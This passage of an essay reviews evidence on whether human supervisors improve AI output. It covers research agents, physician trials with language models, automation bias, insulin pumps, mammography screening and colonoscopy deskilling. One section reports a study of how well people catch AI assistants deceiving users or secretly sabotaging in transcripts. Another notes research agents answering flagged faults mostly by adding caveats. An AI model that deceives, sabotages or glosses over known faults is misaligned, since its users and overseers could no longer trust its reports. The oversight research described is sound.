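Software companies have more data than mathematicians, but much of it measures how often people are involved rather than whether they help. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved.

An engineer can remain involved while writing very little of the code. AI was already generating 75 percent of Google's new code by April, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, and an engineer who types one sentence of direction is still involved. We also can't tell from an engineer's involvement what would have happened without it. Some changes might have failed, some might have turned out the same, and a few might have been better.

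TechSpot also quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on a complex code migration that agents and engineers finished together six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier. Like many clinical studies, this compares the guided system with people working alone and leaves out the agents working without engineers. Estimates of the overall pace of research also lack that comparison. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes an estimate by METR, an evaluation group, that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did before October 2025. Even if that is right, it reflects the help researchers got from better AI and doesn't show how much their guidance improved the AI's results.

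OpenAI has published something closer to an unaided condition. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks on their own.

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

On the shorter tasks, the agents' failure rate fell from 77 percent to 54 percent in seven months. A supervisor can't raise the success rate by more than the share of tasks that fail, so the most a supervisor could add shrank by almost a third. The decline was uneven, and agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve a finished model. OpenAI doesn't give success rates for the same tasks under supervision alongside these estimates, so they don't show how much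 supervisors actually helped.

The missing comparison would be fairly easy to run. An engineer could steer one copy of an agent while a second copy worked on the same task alone, and reviewers could grade both results without knowing which was which. A hospital running such a test could put patients at risk by leaving the second copy unsupervised, but the company would not.

### Choosing the problem and judging the answer

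As machines take over more of the search, the person's work may shift to the beginning and end of it. Some evidence from software fits this. Boonstra (2026), an engineer at Google, writes that fast AI coding moved her team's bottleneck from writing software to reviewing and integrating it. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work agents present as finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

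How much judging people have to do depends on whether a machine can check the answer. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran its mathematics agent, Aletheia, on 700 open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*, 200 of the answers were clear enough to grade. Of these, 137 were wrong and 13 (6.5 percent) were useful. Today's models are far better at mathematics, and a proof checker such as Lean would now reject wrong proofs automatically. But no proof checker can filter out the other 50 or so answers, which were neither wrong nor useful.

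The division between human strategy and machine detail isn't fixed either. In one collaboration that The Decoder describes, Aletheia supplied the overall plan of a proof and human mathematicians worked out the details. So although Alpöge kept the strategic part, people may not always do so.

Machines working alone have looked weakest at research without a clear test of success. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, supplied by the papers' authors. The agents had six days and, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, $3,000 each to spend on running the models. The papers' authors then reviewed the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

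The agents could read the literature, set up equipment and run hundreds of experiments, but they had trouble deciding which idea was worth the time. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day, partly because of poor or artificial data, and neither changed its approach much afterward. Their own reviewing software flagged many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

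Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew a machine had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The main agents also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since surpassed. Still, the result suggests that choosing the question wasn't enough and that the agents also needed someone to tell them when to abandon a line of work. A researcher who looked at the first day's results and redirected the agents might have saved either paper, much as a couple of waypoints might have restarted the robot that stopped exploring after it got past the chair, but the experiment had no guided run to test this.

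## Laboratory experiments on correcting automated recommendations

Laboratory studies of advice often use questions with known answers to score the person alone, the program alone and the two together. Much engineering work omits this comparison.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone, and the two together. They compared each combination with whichever did better alone, the person or the machine. To put different kinds of scores on one scale, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

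On average, the guided systems scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever of the person or the program did better alone (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). They scored 0.64 standard deviations above people working alone.

The average combines results that differ greatly in two ways. The first is whether the task involved choosing or creating. When people chose from a fixed set of options, as in about 85 percent of the results, people and machines together scored 0.27 below the better of the two alone. When they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, they scored 0.19 above it. Only 34 results concerned creation and their true average could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes routine parts that a machine can fill in. Someone writing a report can also keep the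 best parts of two drafts, while someone choosing between two diagnoses has to discard one.

The second difference depends on whether the people or the program performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell 0.54 short of the program when the program was better. One of the pooled studies produced both outcomes with the same interface, the same group of participants and equally accurate programs.

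| Task | People alone | Program alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. The clinical data sets showed that a strong program can produce this pattern without any such difference in judgment. We can use the scores to check the explanation roughly if we assume that people and the program erred independently. To reach 90 percent on the birds, people must have chosen the right answer in about 86 percent of the cases where either they or the program, but not both, were right. On the hotel reviews, they did so in about 60 percent of such cases, which is worse than if they had always followed the program. People therefore seem to have been much better at judging advice about birds,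 which supports Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation.

These experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so their programs are much weaker than today's. Better programs should increase the number of tasks where people lower the score. The later pool of experiments with generative AI had an average shortfall of 0.35, which fits this expectation, though those experiments covered different tasks.

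### Choosing which questions people should answer

If people make many good answers worse, one solution is to show them only the questions where they are likely to help. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and 420 online workers. The questions covered science, fact-finding, long documents, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user.

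On 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini scored 68.9 percent and the workers' majority vote scored 49.9 percent. The best method of dividing the questions between the model and the workers scored 69.3 percent, about four more correct answers than the model alone. Xu and colleagues calculate that a study of this size had only a 5.4 percent chance of detecting such a small effect, so the gain could easily be due to luck.

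The model was wrong and the workers were right on only 8.9 percent of the questions, so even perfect routing between them would have reached only about 78 percent accuracy.

The software used confidence to try to find those questions. It asked GPT-5-mini each question 20 times, took the most common answer, and averaged the confidence values the model output with that answer. The researchers then calibrated these averages on a separate set of questions. The most successful versions sent a question to the workers only if the model's confidence was low and the workers' was high enough.

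This failed partly because the questions that are hard for the model are often hard for people too, so a low confidence score can flag a likely mistake that the person checking it can't correct. On a test set of 122 questions where GPT-5-mini was especially unsure, the model scored 37.7 percent and individual workers scored 28.4 percent.

On the deception transcripts, the model's confidence didn't identify likely mistakes. If you picked one of its right answers and one of its wrong answers at random, the right one had the higher confidence only about half the time. Calibrating the scores can't fix this, because calibration doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

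Xu and colleagues nevertheless consider deception a promising area for human help. In one set of transcripts, people noticed attempts to coax out personal information that the model missed, though they missed suspicious links that it caught. In another set, about secret sabotage, people and the model disagreed on 60 percent of the transcripts. But people scored only 42 percent on that set and the model 58. About two-thirds of the transcripts in the set were deceptive, so answering "suspicious" every time would probably have beaten both scores. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from poor judgment on both sides.

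The researchers also tried showing people the model's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 hard questions, this raised individual workers' accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the model's accuracy. Most of the gain came from questions the model had answered correctly, where people improved from 43.5 to 60.9 percent. Where the model was wrong, they improved from 19.3 to 24.6 percent, which could be due to chance. In those cases, people still adopted its suggestions 61 percent of the time, and they tended to discount the second suggestion even when it was right.

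A third method split each question into smaller parts and asked people only about the parts where the model had low confidence. This helped with fact-finding and long documents, but it scored zero on the deception transcripts. The software had split up the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and none of the parts covered whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

The workers weren't experts, and specialists might have done much better on the science questions. Participants in the "person alone" condition could consult other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively. This may have raised their scores and may have made their mistakes more like the model's.

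An earlier experiment on how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves seemed much more encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) chose tasks that specialists could do but that ordinary people and the AI models of the time could not. Participants who questioned an unreliable model through a chat window scored substantially higher than either they or the model did alone.

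*Confirmation bias* (2025) suggests that some of the gain may have come from participants answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. This strategy can outperform both the person and the model alone, even if nobody finds a flaw in the model's reasoning. It works only when people know things that the model doesn't, and the GPT-5-mini experiment had few questions where they did.

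### Doctors using language models

Medical experiments with trained professionals instead of online workers have had similar results. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without GPT-4 on up to six written cases. Graders scored their diagnoses, evidence and next steps. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median scores were 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, and the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

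A possible reason was that the physicians didn't know how to use a chatbot well. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) therefore built a version of GPT-4 that compares its own diagnoses with the doctor's, lists where they agree and disagree, and critiques both. They tested it on 70 physicians, using cases and a scoring scheme from the earlier trial. Physicians averaged 75 percent without the model, 85 percent when they saw its answer first, and 82 percent when they gave their own first. The model alone averaged 87 percent, not significantly different from the scores of physicians who used it.

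The better design seems to have helped, although the physicians in the second trial also had more experience with AI. Still, comparing opinions took extra work and produced no measurable gain over the model's own answers.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After each answer, they saw a recommendation from a program called CORA, along with the passages it had used from guidelines and textbooks, and could change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

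Despite this apparent success, the physicians were less accurate than CORA alone, which was right in 87.5 percent of the same 736 decisions, as calculated from the reported counts. The physicians made 31 corrective overrides, in which they kept a right answer against a wrong recommendation. They also made 67 harmful overrides. In 61 of these they kept a wrong answer against a right recommendation, and in the other six they dropped a right answer that CORA shared. Human Correction therefore failed, as it did in four of the seven clinical data sets.

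| Study | Doctors | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 50 | 74% | 76% | About 90% |
| Everett and colleagues | 70 | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 | 71% | 83% | 87.5% |

The three studies used different questions and scoring, so the rows aren't comparable. In every row, the doctors improved but still scored below the program. Medical Economics quotes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that reached a similar conclusion about teams of physicians and AI.

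We would expect this from the pooled results, because choosing a diagnosis is a decision. Writing a treatment plan is closer to creation. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked 101 American generalist physicians to write plans for cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Each physician handled two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked.

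Access to AI improved the physicians' plans, but they still scored below leading models working alone. Physicians who used a model exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case and often left out its good recommendations. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4 as they had used it. This is an opportunity for physicians and models to complement each other, because the physician doesn't have to work out which of them is right.

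The scoring may exaggerate how much the physicians missed. The researchers compared each plan with an expert list of appropriate and inappropriate actions, and counted an appropriate action as missing if the plan didn't mention it. A physician who would obviously schedule a follow-up visit but didn't write it down lost points, while language models rarely leave such steps unwritten.

### Planting mistakes in the advice

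None of these studies deliberately made the advice worse, so wrong recommendations were fairly uncommon. Researchers often plant mistakes to measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. In 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reported a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included training in how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

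Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9 percent, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The flawed advice contained errors in half the cases, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of participants in each group consulted the chatbot, so some physicians apparently avoided the bad advice by not asking for it.

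However, the 14-point difference doesn't measure automation bias alone. The trial had no group without advice, and the group with flawed advice also received three fewer correct recommendations. Even physicians who rejected every planted error would probably have scored lower than those who were given the correct answers.

The same problem affects a widely cited experiment on mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82 and 46 percent correctly. Experience helped, but the experiment only compares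 wrong advice with right advice, so we can't tell how many of the images with wrong suggestions the readers would have misjudged on their own.

Wrong advice itself seems to do harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline.

The amount of harm varies a great deal. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue with a program's help. The program was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Under the study's strict definition of adopting an error, the pathologist's accuracy suffered in only 12 of those 120, or one in ten. The program made these errors itself, whereas a researcher who plants an error may choose one plausible enough to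 fool people. The tissue may also have been easier for pathologists to judge for themselves than a short written case would be for a doctor.

### Testing the remedies

Some designers ask people to commit to an answer before they see the machine's, so that the advice can't shape their first impression. Everett and colleagues compared the two orders among physicians. Those who judged first scored three points lower overall than those who saw the model's opinion first, a difference that could be due to chance. They scored 8.9 points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps, which was probably not due to chance.

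This isn't a fair test of whether judging first protects people from bad advice, because the model was usually right and being influenced by it usually helped. Physicians who judged first also had to paste their own answers into the chat, and the model seems to have copied them. In a sample of these cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses reappeared in the model's list 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the model answered first. Such copying makes the model less useful as a second opinion. Software could avoid it by generating the model's answer before the model receives the physician's.

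Judging first also doesn't stop people from changing a right answer to a wrong one. Everyone in the skin disease study answered first, yet the physicians abandoned their answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right and CORA was wrong.

In the pooled experiments, neither explanations nor displays of the program's confidence made a significant difference on average, although explanations should in theory help people spot bad advice by exposing flawed reasoning. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

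The format of an AI's explanation may affect how accurately doctors diagnose. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with working without AI. The bare diagnosis raised it by 5 points and the ranked list by 2.5, but either of these smaller gains could be due to chance.

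Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list. When GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the list followed it 63 to 80 percent of the time, depending on whether the explanation was sound. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning followed it 30 percent of the time, about the same as the 25 to 31 percent for those who saw only the diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent when it gave only a diagnosis). Among cases where its output was equally right or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. The study is therefore better evidence against ranked lists than for explanations. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

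Citations can also mislead people. In the skin disease study, the physicians rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer. When CORA was wrong, they kept a right answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no supporting passage, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a passage supported CORA's answer. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign good and bad citations at random, and the physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. Physicians who already found the answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it.

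A warning about particular recommendations has produced a more promising result. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one on 72 physicians with training in AI. The physicians worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's score on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, yellow or green light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. Those who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

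The light gave the physicians new information because other models had checked the recommendation. Asking a model how confident it is in its own answer adds no such check, and it was useless on the deception transcripts. But a planted error may be unusually easy for other models to catch. If ChatGPT made a mistake by itself, the other models might make it too, and the light would then make the wrong answer look safer. The trial also tested the benchmark score and the light together, so we can't tell what effect either would have had alone. If three models can identify the bad recommendation, it's also worth testing whether they could replace it without the physician.

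### Short sessions and simplified cases

Most of these sessions lasted about an hour or less. The skin disease questions took 20 to 30 minutes, and nobody told the physicians whether CORA had been right, so they had little chance to learn when to trust it. A doctor who uses the same program for a year might discover that it regularly misses a certain rash, and might also stop checking its recommendations, but a half-hour session can't measure either change.

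Many participants were also using an unfamiliar tool, and six of the 70 physicians in the GPT-4 trial didn't fully follow the instructions for using it. No patient would be harmed by a wrong answer, which may have made participants less careful, but also removed the fear of blame that might lead a doctor to accept or reject a recommendation. In the planted-error trials, half the recommendations were wrong, a rate at which a real product would soon be withdrawn. People might notice frequent errors more easily than rare ones, so the results don't directly show how often mistakes would happen on a ward.

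The most serious limitation of these experiments is that a written case gives the person and the program almost the same information. A doctor on a ward can examine the patient, notice that the patient seems more frightened than ill, or remember that the patient often forgets to take pills. Researchers usually leave this broken-leg knowledge out of the written cases. The experiments therefore probably underestimate what a supervisor could contribute, although we can't tell from them by how much.

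Some newer studies are more realistic. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a program that made suggestions aloud while doctors were still questioning a simulated patient. According to the paper, most earlier randomized trials used fixed written cases or structured tasks.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors in a trial in real clinics were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier barely beat chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This suggests the doctors weren't copying blindly, but the notes would also look alike if they had ignored the chatbot or if its assessments had mostly matched what they would have concluded anyway.

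## Trials with patients: insulin delivery, cancer screening and colonoscopy

In most laboratory studies of diagnosis, the doctor and the program work from the same written case. But a person with type 1 diabetes knows they are about to eat lunch before their insulin pump can detect the meal. Trials of these pumps can therefore measure how giving the pump this small piece of guidance affects people's actual blood sugar.

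### Telling an insulin pump about a meal

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar (glucose). An automated insulin delivery system supplies it in a loop. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a controller (software on the pump or a phone) predicts how glucose will change, and the pump adjusts the insulin dose based on that prediction. The next readings show the effect of the adjustment.

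Insulin from a pump acts slowly. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*, a 2011 review, puts the delay in absorption at 30 to 100 minutes. If the user announces a meal, the pump can deliver most of the dose straight away. Otherwise, the controller can't respond until glucose rises, and the first few readings don't distinguish a snack from a large meal or a sensor error. A cautious controller then delivers too little insulin, and glucose climbs too high. An aggressive one may deliver so much that insulin is still being absorbed after the food has stopped raising glucose, and the pump can't remove it. Very low glucose can make a person lose consciousness, so designers had good reason to rely on the user to announce meals.

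According to *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026), all commercial systems still need users to enter their carbohydrates, exactly or roughly, for the best results. The exception is OpenAPS, a family of open-source controllers that people with diabetes developed. When glucose rises unexpectedly, OpenAPS delivers a series of very small insulin doses and cuts the background supply, so more of the insulin acts early and less lingers.

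Lal and colleagues describe two randomized trials that ran an OpenAPS controller with and without meal announcements. In the first, a crossover trial at a residential camp, 16 adolescents spent three days in each of three modes: entering the amount of carbohydrate, describing the meal roughly, or entering nothing. Average time in the target range was between 79.9 and 83.3 percent in all three modes, but a trial this small and short could easily have missed a real difference. Dangerously low glucose was slightly more common when the adolescents counted carbohydrates (about 1 percent of the time, against zero in the other two modes). Wrong guidance might explain this, because someone who overestimates a meal gets too much insulin, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

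The second trial, CLOSE-IT, assigned adults to separate groups instead of switching them between modes. Everyone announced meals for 12 weeks, then half stopped announcing them for the next 12 weeks while the others continued. In preliminary results from 2025, glucose was in range 66 percent of the time for those who stopped and 69 percent for those who continued. After adjustment, the gap was 2.2 percentage points, or about half an hour a day. The margin of error runs from an hour and a half less time in range per day to 24 minutes more for those who stopped.

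So announcing meals seems to help little with this controller, but that isn't true of every controller. Lal and colleagues report that commercial systems had difficulty controlling glucose after unannounced meals in pilot trials, and that as of January 2026 no regulator had cleared one to work without announcements. In *The CRUMB study* (2026), 20 children on two commercial systems ate breakfasts, some announced and some not. Glucose rose more in the first two hours after the announced breakfasts, but there was no significant difference after four hours. The breakfasts contained only 30 grams of carbohydrate, so the study didn't test how the pumps would handle a large dinner.

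The unannounced mode isn't completely unaided either. Users may still have to tell the system about exercise, and they deal with blocked tubes and failed sensors. OpenAPS also has more settings than any other system, and somebody with expertise has to choose them, so part of the guidance has moved from mealtimes to setup. (One of the review's authors is affiliated with OpenAPS, which may color its view of the alternatives.)

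Even with crude guidance, an automated system can do better than a person managing insulin alone. Lal and colleagues describe a crossover trial in which 32 adults entered the same 50-gram meal every time, whatever they ate. Their glucose was in range 79 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent when they managed their insulin without automation. Outside trials, many users, particularly younger ones, forget to announce meals or misjudge them. For these users, a controller that loses only half an hour a day in range without announcements could easily do better than one that depends on them.

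### Reading mammograms with a program

Cancer screening trials are much larger, but they lack a different condition. Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to regular mammograms, and two radiologists normally read each one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the MASAI trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with a program called Transpara.

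Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each examination scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on the images for the radiologists.

| Measure | With Transpara | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
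| Sensitivity (share of known cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The reading counts, which amount to 44 percent less work, come from an earlier analysis by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, which reviews all three of the trial's main reports, gives the detection rates.

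Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled round. They are the best check on whether the lighter reading let dangerous cancers through. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the result as 12 percent fewer interval cancers, 82 against 93, but a difference of 11 could easily be luck. The trial did show that the rate with Transpara was unlikely to be much worse. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 percent, and the margin of error runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more.

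The extra cancers found at screening are harder to interpret. Based on the sensitivity figures, radiologists with Transpara found about 338 cancers and pairs of radiologists without it found about 262. That is 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer before the next round, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have come to light by then. Some may be dangerous cancers caught years early, which is the purpose of screening. Others may grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, in which case finding them led only to unnecessary treatment. MASAI did not measure how often this happened, or deaths from breast cancer.

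### What the radiologist adds to the program

MASAI compares Transpara guided by radiologists with radiologists working without it. At least one radiologist read each examination, so the trial can't show how Transpara would have performed by itself.

The figures suggest that the radiologists prevented many false alarms. Judging by the reading counts, Transpara gave roughly a tenth of the women its top score, but in an interim analysis the radiologists recalled only 2.2 percent of the women for more tests. Recalling every woman with a top score would have caused several times as many false alarms. However, a top score only means that two radiologists should examine the images, and a hospital relying on the program alone to decide on recalls would set a stricter cutoff and miss more cancers.

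In a Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026), the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers that screening had found, and a newer version gave it to 93.5 percent. The share of these cancers that radiologists found despite a lower score from the program therefore fell from 12.9 to 6.5 percent. Both versions also gave the top score to about 45 percent of interval cancers, which screening had missed. Radiologists and the program could therefore complement each other, because each catches cancers that the other would miss.

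Old records are an imperfect way to judge how well a program works alone. If the program flags a cancer that the radiologist missed, and the woman has no symptoms yet, it counts as a false alarm in the records. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026) notes that the evidence that programs match a single radiologist comes mainly from such records and from test sets with unusually many cancers.

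Prospective studies avoid this by sending women for tests when the program flags them. In 2023, Dembrower and colleagues at Sweden's Karolinska Institute had a program and two radiologists read the same mammograms. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports that the program alone performed about as well as the two radiologists. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist plus the program found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists.

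This comes close to the full three-way comparison, but here too the program didn't act entirely alone. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), examinations above a set risk score went to a conference of radiologists even if neither reader had picked them out, so radiologists could still dismiss the program's false alarms before any woman came back for tests. The two readers also couldn't see the program's results, so the study doesn't show whether a radiologist who sees a wrong score would correct it.

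In a Spanish trial with 31,301 women, a program set aside low-risk examinations as normal, and radiologists read only the rest, with the program's help. France's Institut national du cancer describes the trial as paired, so the researchers also applied ordinary double reading to the same women. According to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, the new strategy excluded two-thirds of examinations from human reading and found more cancers overall. Compared with double reading, it must therefore have found more additional cancers among the examinations that radiologists read with help than it missed among those the program cleared alone. Double reading by radiologists seems to have added little for those two-thirds.

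*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which a program screened 900 people with diabetes for retinal damage, with no specialist checking its answers. The program detected 87.2 percent of cases and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of healthy patients, which met the targets agreed with the US Food and Drug Administration. The trial did not compare the program with a system guided by a specialist.

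Trials with patients can follow a missed cancer for two years, which studies of written cases cannot do, but they rarely include all three conditions. The Spanish design makes it safer to include the program working alone, because every woman still gets the ordinary double reading while the trial records the program's decisions.

### Bainbridge's argument about unused skills

A hospital that keeps a doctor in charge of a program relies on the doctor being able to work without it. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation weakens this ability. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where operators who had once run a process by hand now watched a computer do it.

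Operators still had to take over when something went wrong. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. But physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may handle the controls like a beginner. Operators also usually take over because the process is behaving strangely, which takes more skill than normal operation.

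Knowledge also fades without frequent use, and people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on skills their operators had learned through manual control, which later generations would never acquire. An operator who takes over suddenly also lacks a sense of what the process has been doing. On manual plants, operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get one.

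Just watching is no easier. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even motivated people couldn't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. An alarm can alert the operator, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. More fundamentally, Bainbridge wrote that the monitor "has been given an impossible task," because if engineers installed the computer to make better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good basis for judging which of its decisions to reject.

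Bainbridge recommended a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, since they get the least practice. The argument is persuasive, but it is based mostly on how skills work in general and doesn't cover how quickly a particular skill fades or whether it comes back.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

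Loss of skill is fairly easy to measure in colonoscopy. An endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera, and a program can draw a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp. Endoscopists who find more adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) prevent more cancers. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

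Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced such a program in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done on days without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648), a drop of 6 points with a margin of error ranging from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The 19 endoscopists averaged more than 27 years' experience, and each had done over 2,000 colonoscopies.

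That is a large drop for people with so much practice, but a before-and-after study can't establish that AI caused it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those done with AI, so a heavier workload might be responsible (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). But Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mostly to the suspension of Poland's screening program in January 2022, which freed time for other patients, so the endoscopists' total workload may not have risen much.

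The suspension creates a different problem, because the centers filled the time with people from their waiting lists, who may have been less likely to have adenomas. The later group was slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and included more men, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and whether the patient had alarming symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower. But they didn't know why 37 percent of the patients had come in, so they couldn't adjust for every relevant difference.

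The drop was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent for the five female endoscopists and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent for the 14 men. The women did about a quarter of the later procedures but accounted for roughly two-thirds of the drop. Rates fell most at centers where they had been high beforehand, as one would expect if some of them had been high by luck. The number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) found per procedure didn't change.

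If the effect is real, three months seems a short time for a skill built over decades to decay. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Such a decline would be a lapse of attention rather than the fading skill that Bainbridge described, and would probably be easier to reverse.

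### Later studies of the same question

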